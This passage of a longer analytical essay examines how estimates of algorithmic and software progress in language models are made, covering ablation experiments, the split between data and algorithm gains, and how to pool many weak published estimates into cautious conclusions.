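- Later models are more likely to have had reasoning training, so they use more compute for each answer.

All three would make the estimate too high. The evidence on tuning is mixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models' abilities on benchmarks that leading developers report and on benchmarks they don't. Models did 0.12 units better on the reported ones, about the gain from doubling compute at the average slope, but chance could explain the difference. The test covered only 19 benchmarks, all from 2024 or later. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that equal task training removed most of the apparent progress on the older MMLU and GSM8K.

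The MIRI researcher regarded reasoning training as genuine algorithmic progress, much like the invention of the Transformer. The critic replied that training compute is no longer a good measure of cost if a model needs far more compute to answer. Epoch AI estimates the gain from reasoning models at around 10×, including the gain from longer thinking. A one-time gain of that size within a two-year period would multiply the yearly rate by about 3.2, so removing it would reduce a rate of 16× per year to about 5×.

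Despite these objections, the critic agreed that 3× per year was too low for catch-up. That figure, from Ho and colleagues, covers only initial training, while the catch-up rate also includes post-training enhancements. Developers who are catching up can also train on the answers of stronger models, as with Orca, but the leading developer cannot. An evaluator estimating how soon smaller developers could reproduce a dangerous ability should include that advantage. A forecaster who applied the catch-up rate to the frontier would probably overestimate progress there.

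## Checking estimates from papers against new experiments

Controlled experiments can remove many of the problems with published comparisons. The table shows what researchers hold fixed and which problem each choice removes.

| Held fixed | Problem removed |
|---|---|
| Model family | A newer design can't take credit for the technique, or the technique for a newer design. |
| Training data | Leaked questions and practice on the task affect both models equally. |
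| Tuning effort | A carelessly tuned baseline no longer inflates the gain. |
| Test set-up | Prompts, token limits and scoring rules can't favour one model's group. |
| Benchmarks named in advance | Nobody can run ten tests and publish the best two. |

The experimenters also decide how much compute each model gets, which removes the selection bias that Whitfill described. Random error remains, and the models they can afford to train are usually far smaller than the ones people want to know about.

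The main experimental check on an estimate from papers tested the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from published language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain from its parts. They first released the paper in November 2025 and have since revised many of its numbers.

### Removing one improvement at a time

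An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one component of a system and measures how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 1/50,000 the size of GPT-3. They replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, tried several learning rates for each version, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss on web text.

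| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method for updating the parameters | SGD, a simpler method | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
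| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two other schedules | under 1.05 |

At this loss, the modern Transformer as a whole had a gain of 7.9× over the LSTM. Three further gains are hard to measure in such small models, so the team took them from the literature. These were 2× for mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each token), 1.68× for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and up to 3× for better data. Multiplying the four figures gives about 80, and 22,000 is still 275 times as large.

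### Gains that do not multiply

To test whether separate gains multiply, the team built a "Retro" Transformer with four components changed back at once: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. If the gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

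These two shortfalls are one result, because the prediction of 21.7 already includes the measured gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, and nearly all of its error comes from the same four components. The size of the error also depends on how the gain is calculated. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Using individual training runs instead, the team found gains of 2.7 and 5.9, which makes the product of 3.55 about 1.3 times too high rather than 2.7 times.

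Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components work well together, so an old component does more harm in a modern system than it did in the systems of its time. Suppose two changes triple efficiency together but do nothing alone. Removing either one from the finished system loses the whole threefold gain, so multiplying the results of the two ablations gives a ninefold gain instead of the actual threefold gain.

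Published gains usually come from adding a technique to an older system, which can produce a different error. The same two changes, added one at a time, would each show a gain of 1, meaning no improvement, and the product of their gains would be too low. But if two techniques do the same job, such as a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and training in such reasoning, each looks useful alone and the product is too high. The experiment shows that multiplying gains is unsafe, but its factor of 2.7 can't be used directly to correct gains like those in the 2023 survey.

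### Why the Transformer's gain grows

Small models had accounted for so little of the 22,000 that the team next tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted this curve to the best results at each amount of compute:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

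L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the team's estimate of the loss that no model could remove. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

These exponents determine how fast the gain grows. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, the Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The gain is C divided by that amount, so it grows as C^0.28, or about 1.9 times for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so its disadvantage barely grows with compute. Changing the optimiser from AdamW to SGD also had little effect on the exponent.

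At the compute typical of 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the curves imply a gain of about 77. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60 from published models, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gave 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. These estimates agree fairly closely given how differently they were made, and the experiment needed only a modest extrapolation to reach 2017 levels of compute.

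### From 2017 to 2023

The team then extended the curves to the compute of 2023 and added other improvements. The total was about 3,360:

| Source | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Changing from the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 |
| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | about 2.6 |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains become sums. Both depend on the amount of compute.

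Gundlach and colleagues calculated the figure of 3.7 rather than measuring it in an experiment. Before the Chinchilla paper, OpenAI researchers (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) had published an influential rule that favored larger models and less data. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Chinchilla's scaling law is correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and 7 at 10²³. They acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers followed.

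The reconstructed total is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. In the first version of the paper, the total was 6,930, which is smaller by a factor of only 3.2. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract still gives 6,930. The share due to the two compute-dependent changes is more dependable than the total, because it stayed near 90% between the versions while the total halved.

A sensitivity analysis in the revised paper shows that the total depends strongly on the difference between the two exponents. The Transformer's exponent exceeds the LSTM's by 0.026. If the team makes this difference 25% smaller or larger, but keeps the curves tied to the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint the range is 17 to 2.16 million, but the altered curves no longer fit the measurements. The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001, far less than the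 0.0065 change tested. The team expects most of the uncertainty to come from tuning, the data and the assumed value of 1.9.

The experiment's range of 485 to 35,860 is compatible with the estimate of 22,000 from published models, but it would also be compatible with a figure 40 times lower. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, the range corresponds to yearly rates of about 1.8× to 2.6×, which makes the spread look much smaller. These rates don't account for the other sources of error.

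### The same models, two rates of progress

When an efficiency gain depends on compute, the yearly rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% per year, but the same models' gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

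*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online forum post, describes a hypothetical case in which developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards only train larger models. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at 2025 compute than at 2018 compute, a method that assumes the same gain at every scale will show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, or about 1.4× per year.

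The distinction matters when forecasting progress under a limit on training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) used the paper's original figures to compare the two cases. With compute rising as it did historically, the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold, a doubling every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it was 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months, and almost all of it came from the switch to Transformers. A forecaster who applied the historical rate to capped training runs would probably expect too much progress. Forethought also points out that more compute could make new kinds of improvement available, in which case forecasts based on past gains could be too high or too low.

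### What the small models could not test

The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho points out that reaching the compute of recent models requires extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. The growth of the gain could slow down or speed up in that range. Ho adds, after speaking with Gundlach, that the team had little compute. He also cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and who says that many improvements look good in small models but fail in large ones.

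A new experiment can also have a poorly tuned baseline. Gundlach and colleagues tried hard to avoid this. They removed dropout, a standard safeguard against memorising small datasets, because the LSTM did better without it, and they checked that two layers were no better than one. But they found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have studied Transformer scaling for years. Better LSTM settings could reduce the measured gap or even change the exponents.

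Mixture of experts may also help more at larger scales. The reconstruction uses a fixed gain of 2×, but Forethought cites two later studies that estimate 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰. Using 7 instead would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800, and using 20 would raise it to 33,600, so the choice of this one published estimate can account for the entire shortfall.

Critics have objected that the team tested only about six improvements, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens more. One of these, the Muon optimiser, may give a gain of about 2× by itself. The team replied that the paper covers 2012 to 2023, the same period as the 22,000 figure, and that most of the missing techniques came later. This is a fair defence of the comparison with Ho and colleagues, but it also means that the experiment offers little evidence about the rate of progress since 2023.

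### Data or algorithms?

The experiments all used the same training text, so they could not measure the contribution of better data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training method as the much weaker Llama 2. He attributes almost all of the improvement to larger datasets that developers matched more closely to the tasks people test. He also notes that two training-data suppliers each had revenues of around $1 billion, which he believes came mostly from large AI developers.

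Ho finds much of this persuasive. In his Epoch AI post, he notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10× per year, his best guess, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Capabilities also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale. He thinks both explanations are partly right but is not sure that either fully accounts for the gains.

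Millidge proposed a test in which an old and a new model design are each trained on both an old and a new dataset, with the same compute each time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a larger version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every run used the same tokeniser and context length. They scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different data.

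At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a gain of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the improvement came from data. If a survey compared an enhanced model trained on 2025 data with a plain model trained on 2019 data, its estimate for the technique could therefore include a gain of about 12 that came from the data.

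These gains do not multiply either. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57× per year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives 44×. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because a fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add in score points multiply in compute only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Scores on multiple-choice tests flatten out near the level of guessing, which may explain part of the gap between 15× and 44×. The scores are also noisy, since each of the 49 combinations behind the 88% figure had only one run.

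The choice of benchmark probably affected the result for data. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the 2019 dataset, presumably because OLMES mostly tests ordinary English text. A coding benchmark could have reversed that order. Small models may also benefit more than large ones from carefully filtered data. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. By contrast, some of the main benefits of newer model designs, such as stable training in very large models, hardly appear in small models. The 12-to-3.7 split could therefore be quite different for a leading model.

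The two experiments do not contradict each other, because Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed collection of text, as Ho and colleagues mostly had, while Patel and Han measured benchmark scores. A dataset full of exam-style questions can raise a benchmark score considerably without making a model much better at predicting ordinary web pages. One of Gundlach's co-authors made this point in reply to Millidge's post, after a reader suggested that the unexplained part of the 22,000 capped the contribution of data at about 3×. The co-author said the team had never claimed that data accounts for the unexplained part, and that the paper does not explain improvements in capability more broadly. The revision would in any case have doubled the suggested cap.

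Estimates can also be checked more cheaply against an existing result. A small open project called nanochat matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this 600-fold saving into 6× for cheaper hardware, 5× for better algorithms, 2.5× for software that uses the hardware better and 8× for data. The last three figures are guesses, and many other sets of numbers would multiply to 600. On that split, though, algorithms and data together gave 40× in seven years, or 1.7× per year, close to the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured. Both figures describe small models, start from GPT-2 and exclude post-training, which has produced many of the largest recent improvements.

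### When to run an experiment

An experiment is worth running if the published evidence leaves a range wide enough to change a decision, and the experiment can narrow that range at the scale that matters. Suppose an evaluator's safety margin allows for a tenfold gain. The published scores for correct rewards in *Spurious Rewards* imply an 8-fold or 87-fold gain, depending on the starting score, so the evaluator can't tell whether the margin is wide enough. Rerunning the original model with the paper's prompt and with a better one takes a few hours and no training, and would show how much of the difference comes from the test set-up.

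Many small experiments stop being useful when their results have to be extrapolated to much larger scales. Suppose researchers measure a technique's gain at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, each with a typical error of a factor of 1.3, and extend the line through both points to 10²³. The typical error there is a factor of about 2.6, even if the true trend is a straight line. If the published range is already narrower than that, the money is better spent on finding more published results or on one larger run.

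The smallest useful experiment on a prompt, tool or scaffold requires no training. Researchers test three sizes of open model from one family on the same 1,000 questions, with and without the technique. The three scores without the technique give the slope of the scaling curve, and the differences between each model's two scores show whether the gain changes with model size. The researchers should choose the benchmark and write both prompts before they see any results, and spend as long on the baseline prompt as on the one for the technique.

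Testing a technique that changes the initial training takes more compute, but not necessarily very much. Two versions, three budgets (10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP) and three random seeds make 18 runs, totaling about 6.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues tuned each model with eight short trials of 5% of the full training length, and the same tuning here would add about 13%. One graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the runs and the tuning in a little over two days. Finding the best model size for each budget would take several times as long. For comparison, the final experiments behind the figure of 3,360 took three days on eight older processors.

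If the aim is to combine several techniques, the researchers should also train a version with all of them, because measuring each gain separately doesn't show how much those gains overlap. They should report the gain at each budget as well as any extrapolation. Gains of 1.5, 2 and 3 at the three budgets would suggest that the technique helps larger models more, and reporting only the average of about 2 would hide that.

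## When many weak estimates are informative together

Davidson and colleagues trusted their set of estimates more than any single one, and drew from it the fairly strong conclusion that cheap techniques can bring improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times as much training compute. They added that experiments could identify the most misleading estimates, which researchers could then correct or exclude.

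Pooling many estimates averages out unrelated errors, such as one group's luck with its test questions or a surveyor's overestimate of the compute behind another group's model. A bias that most of the papers share, such as comparison with an undertrained model, remains in the pooled estimate.

### How much averaging helps

Gains are ratios, so it makes sense to average their logarithms. On a base-10 scale, each estimate is the sum of three parts:

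log(estimate) = log(typical gain) + S + e

S is an error that all the estimates share. The last part, e, is specific to one estimate and includes real differences between techniques. Let σ be the standard deviation of S and e together, and let ρ be the share of the variance that comes from S. Any two estimates then have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n estimates leaves S as it was and divides the variance of the rest by n:

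variance of the mean = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If σ is 0.5, a single estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3. The table shows the typical error of the average, also as a factor.

| Number of estimates | ρ = 0 (independent) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 13 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

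With 13 estimates, the typical error is a factor of 1.4 if they are independent and 2.0 if their correlation (ρ) is 0.3. At that correlation, reading another 87 papers only reduces the error to 1.9, because 13 estimates contain as much information as 2.8 independent ones and an unlimited number would contain only as much as 3.3 (1/ρ).

The formula treats the shared error as equally likely to be upward or downward. If the direction is known, as it often is here, the average itself needs to move, not just have a wider margin.

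### Correcting the 2023 survey for a shared bias

Excluding the row that combines fine-tuning with majority voting, the survey's summary table gives gains for 13 techniques. Two of them have two figures each, the lower being 5 for fine-tuning on scientific papers and 130 for InstructGPT. Using those lower figures, the gains in order are 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 13, 20, 22, 26, 26, 43 and 130, with a median of 13.

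The spread of these numbers doesn't measure their shared error, because an error that raises every value by the same factor leaves the spread of their logarithms unchanged. That spread, measured as a standard deviation, is 0.39. If the errors were independent, we could divide this by √13, and the average would typically be accurate to within a factor of about 1.3. But a σ of 0.5 with a ρ of 0.3 would produce almost the same spread, about 0.42, and the average would typically be off by a factor of 2.0.

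We can't measure the shared bias from the data, so the practical approach is to assume a size for it and see which conclusions still hold. The next table divides every gain by 5 and then by 10.

| | As published | Divided by 5 | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gain | 13 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Techniques with a gain of 10 or more | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Techniques with a gain above 5 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Techniques with a gain above 1 | 13 | 12 | 7 |

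Inflation on this scale is possible. By the rough figures from earlier sections, an undertrained comparison model inflates a gain by a factor of about 2.2 and publishing the best of five benchmark results by about 2.4, or about 5 together. Practice on similar test questions could add another factor of 1.9, bringing the total to about 10. All three would rarely apply in full to one technique, but a badly tested baseline can inflate a gain tenfold by itself, as the two starting scores for *Spurious Rewards* show.

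The claim that a typical gain is above 5 fails if the shared inflation exceeds 2.6. The claim of one or two orders of magnitude is less robust, because if it means that the typical gain is at least 10, it fails once the inflation exceeds 1.3.

The claim that techniques requiring little one-time compute help is much safer. Ten of the 13 techniques take less than 1% of the original training compute to add, and even a gain of 1.3 is equivalent to 30% more training compute. Some of them use far more compute for each answer, so this comparison covers only the one-time compute. Dividing the gains by 10 also pushes four of them below 1, which would mean that those techniques make models worse. Tests on a single model contradict that. One of the four, a set of techniques for DeepMind's programming model AlphaCode, raised the share of problems that a 1-billion-parameter version solved from 6.7% to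 12.2%. Tests like this don't convert the improvement into compute, so undertrained larger models can't affect the result.

The choice of benchmark matters about as much as the assumed bias. The median falls to 6 if we take the lowest usable gain the survey gives for each technique, counting tests on which Toolformer and InstructGPT showed no improvement, and rises to 26 if we take the highest gain for each.

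### Lower bounds in the median

Nine of the 13 gains are lower bounds and the other four are approximate values. Replacing a lower bound with the true gain cannot lower the median, so if every comparison were fair, the median would be at least 13. The data put no upper limit on it, because more than half of the true gains could be anywhere above their bounds. Dividing by 5 gives a median of at least 2.6, so the survey no longer shows that the typical gain is above 5, although it could be.

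Both kinds of figure are needed, because dropping the lower bounds would remove most of the strongest techniques and dropping the approximate values would remove most of the weakest. The nine lower bounds have a median of 22 and the four approximate values have a median of 7, even though a bound should be lower than the value it stands for. This is because a surveyor gets a bound when the enhanced model beats the model it is compared with, and usually has to settle for an approximate value when it falls short.

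The median also depends on which sizes of model OpenAI happened to train. The median of 13 comes from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to answer questions with a web browser. Using eight times as many human demonstrations improved it more than increasing its size from 13 to 175 billion parameters, which gives a lower bound of 175/13, or about 13. This figure measures the benefit of more demonstrations, not of the browser. If the smaller model had had 30 billion parameters, the same reasoning would have given a bound of 6, and the survey's median would have been 10.

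### Pooling by judgement: the total gain from all techniques

We can also pool estimates to gauge how much all the techniques achieve together. Multiplying their individual gains is unsafe, as the experiments on model components showed. In their work for SaferAI, Lifland, Becker and Simeon Campos instead judged how well the techniques combine, which they called composability.

They first converted each gain into a guess at the gain on an "average task". WebGPT's gain on question answering was about 20, for example, but they judged it relevant to only two fifths of the tasks they cared about, so they used 8. For chain-of-thought prompting they chose 3, which is between the original paper's 9 and the lower figures from newer models.

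Within each type of technique, they raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1, called the composability, before multiplying it by the larger gain. A composability of 0 means the technique with the smaller gain adds nothing, and 1 means the gains multiply in full. Few-shot prompting had a gain of 26 and chain of thought had a gain of 3, with a composability of 0.5, so their combined gain was 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45.

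They then combined the five types, from the largest total (C₀) to the smallest (C₄), using a constant M:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

By October 2023 the totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying them would give about 860 million. Lifland and Becker set M at 0.6, which gives about 45,000. Their fitted trend was a tenfold increase per year. The table shows their yearly rates for other values of M and the totals the formula implies.

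| M | Increase per year | Total gain by October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4× | 1,200 |
| 0.45 | 6× | 5,700 |
| 0.6 | 10× | 45,000 |
| 0.8 | 40× | 2.4 million |

Lifland and Becker considered all four values of M defensible, so the answer depends mostly on M, which nobody has measured. Their main evidence for high composability was that LATS and ReAct seemed to combine almost perfectly on HotpotQA, with a joint gain of about 1,850 compared with a product of 1,600. This may be an artefact, because Davidson and colleagues had measured LATS's 39-point improvement from ReAct's score. If the write-up used the same 39 points, adding ReAct's 9 points over a plain prompt would necessarily give about the joint figure.

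The table behind the calculation also seems to contain an error. The running total for data techniques jumps from 30 to 134 when a technique with a composability of 0 is added, but it should stay at 30. Correcting this lowers the total gain at an M of 0.6 from 45,000 to about 19,000.

A gain of 45,000 is hard to believe. It would mean that GPT-3 with all the techniques of 2023 matched, on an average task, a plain model trained with about 700 times the compute of GPT-4. Lifland and Becker thought it practically impossible for such techniques to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They asked readers not to take the yearly rate too seriously and suggested measuring performance directly on the tasks of interest instead.

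They also listed several biases, some upward and some downward, and expected them to roughly cancel out. Without an estimate of how large each bias is, there is little reason to expect this.

### Epoch AI's review of yearly rates

Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI collected estimates of software progress. The estimates for initial training range from about 1.1× to 300× per year, including error margins. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and declined to endorse a precise figure. His best guess, which also covered post-training, was 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and he warned that his guess might change from one day to the next.

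That interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.55 on the logarithmic scale, slightly more than the 0.5 assumed above for a single weak estimate. Ho therefore gives the whole literature no more weight than one such estimate would deserve. This seems about right, given how much the studies have in common.

All the estimates in Ho's chart come from data on existing models, not experiments, so the studies share many weaknesses. Ho acknowledges this but still finds a rate of several times per year believable, partly because different approaches give similar rates, and he writes, "I doubt that's just a coincidence".

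When several estimates agree, it is probably not a coincidence, but shared data could also explain the agreement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, checks its main estimate of 6× in two ways. Directly tracking the least compute needed for a given ability gives a median of about 10×. Among models with similar compute, ability rose by about 0.4 units per year, or roughly 11× at the average slope. The three figures are close, but they come from the same models, ability scores and compute estimates. Their agreement suggests that the choice of formula is not the main problem, but if developers had tuned newer models to the benchmarks, all three would be too high.

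Other studies overlap in less obvious ways. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes its compute figures from Epoch AI and its capability scores from Artificial Analysis. *The Price of Progress* (2025), led by Hans Gundlach, uses prices instead of training compute and finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Its data also come from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis.

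Even expert opinions can be counted twice. The forum post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares its own pooled rate with the views of Ho and another researcher, which correspond to about 4.5× per year, less than half of Ho's best guess in his review. Anyone who cites both the post and the review as support is partly counting Ho's opinion twice.

### Similar numbers for different quantities

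Estimates can also agree because readers overlook what each one measures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes three well-known figures that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that the match means very little:

- The first, from Ho and colleagues, is an estimate of training efficiency that may mostly reflect the growing advantage of Transformers at larger scales.
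- The second is a guess of 4× per year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which may count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%, until its engineers restore it to 60%. Calling this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain double-counts it if the new chips already appear in full as growth in compute.
- The third, about 3× per year from *The Price of Progress* after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, is about the cost of running models. The post attributes most of it to small models that learn from ever better large ones.

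The post's writer has no experience of training language models and is puzzled by Amodei's figure. Some commenters suggested that Amodei meant only the current rate, which would make 4× easier to accept. Even if these explanations are partly wrong, a fall in running costs can't confirm an estimate of training efficiency. The same objection applies to Ho's review, which cites Amodei as support.

Agreement is useful evidence to the extent that the estimates would have differed if the claim were false. If software progress were only 1.3× per year, most of the observational estimates would still be pushed up by benchmark tuning, scale dependence and the uncounted compute used to train the larger models that smaller ones learn from. Their agreement on "several times per year" is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of studies.

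Ho's better support comes from sources that have less in common. A study of image classifiers, which used different models and tests, also gave a rate of about 2.5× per year, although both of its researchers also worked on the language model study. Ho also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, which implies a rate of 2× to 5×. This comparison doesn't rely on guesses about the yearly trend, but practice for MMLU could still distort it.

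Experiments give more independent estimates, and lower ones. The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the gain over a decade at perhaps only 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 1.35× per year, with much larger gains at larger scales. Taken together, the evidence strongly supports a rate above 1× per year and makes a rate of several times per year plausible for large models, but it does not distinguish well between 3× and 10×.

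### Testing a pooled claim

Before relying on a pooled estimate, a reader can check whether different kinds of evidence support it. Ten regressions on the same list of models count as one kind, so it is best to average them first and count the average as a single estimate. A controlled experiment, a retest by another group or a comparison within a single model adds more than another such regression would.

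Leaving out one estimate at a time shows whether the result depends on an outlier. For the 2023 survey, the median stays between 11.5 and 16.5 whichever technique is left out. Leaving out a whole group is a harder test because it can reveal a problem that the group shares. Seven of the techniques rely on the largest GPT-3 or PaLM model, both of which were undertrained. Without those seven, the median is 10. Undertraining therefore doesn't explain most of the typical gain, although the remaining six techniques have other weaknesses, such as unknown compute.

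The MIRI researcher did a similar check after a critic questioned the influence of two large models. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he pointed to three capability levels that included neither model and still gave rates of about 16× to 26× per year. He also said that leaving out commercial models with unknown compute probably made his estimate too low. Because he stated the direction of this remaining error, readers can adjust the figure themselves or object.

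The conclusion should also be coarse enough to still hold if the estimates share a plausible bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that techniques applied after the initial training can significantly improve capabilities at low cost, which is about as much as the 2023 survey can support. The report also extrapolates a rate of 3× per year to a 27-fold improvement in training efficiency by the end of 2026, but over three years, Ho's interval of 2× to 50× per year would give between 8-fold and 125,000-fold.

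Some questions need more precision than pooling can provide. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers. One condition is that efficiency must grow faster than research effort, which Tadepalli estimates grows by 0.86 per year on a natural-log scale. He pooled four estimates of efficiency growth, one from running costs and three from training, and got 0.92 (2.5× per year), with a range of 0.42 to 2.02 (1.5× to 7.5×). That range includes 0.86, so the pooled estimate doesn't settle whether the condition is met.

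The central estimate barely meets the efficiency condition, and the range includes values that clearly meet it and values that clearly miss it. In Tadepalli's simulations, the acceleration occurred in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Ho's best guess of 10× lies above Tadepalli's entire range, partly because Ho includes post-training and Tadepalli is mainly interested in the cost of running models. A forecaster who used 10× here would conclude that the efficiency condition is comfortably met.

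A good report of a pooled estimate gives the number and type of comparisons, the published result, the result under a stated bias, and the conclusion that holds in both cases. For the 2023 survey, it could read:

In 13 comparisons published between 2020 and 2023, the median gain from a post-training technique was equivalent to using at least 13 times the training compute. Most of these comparisons used benchmarks that the techniques' inventors chose. If shared biases inflated every figure fivefold, the median would still be at least 2.6 times. We are therefore confident that these techniques improve capabilities even when they need little compute, but not that a typical gain is equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute.
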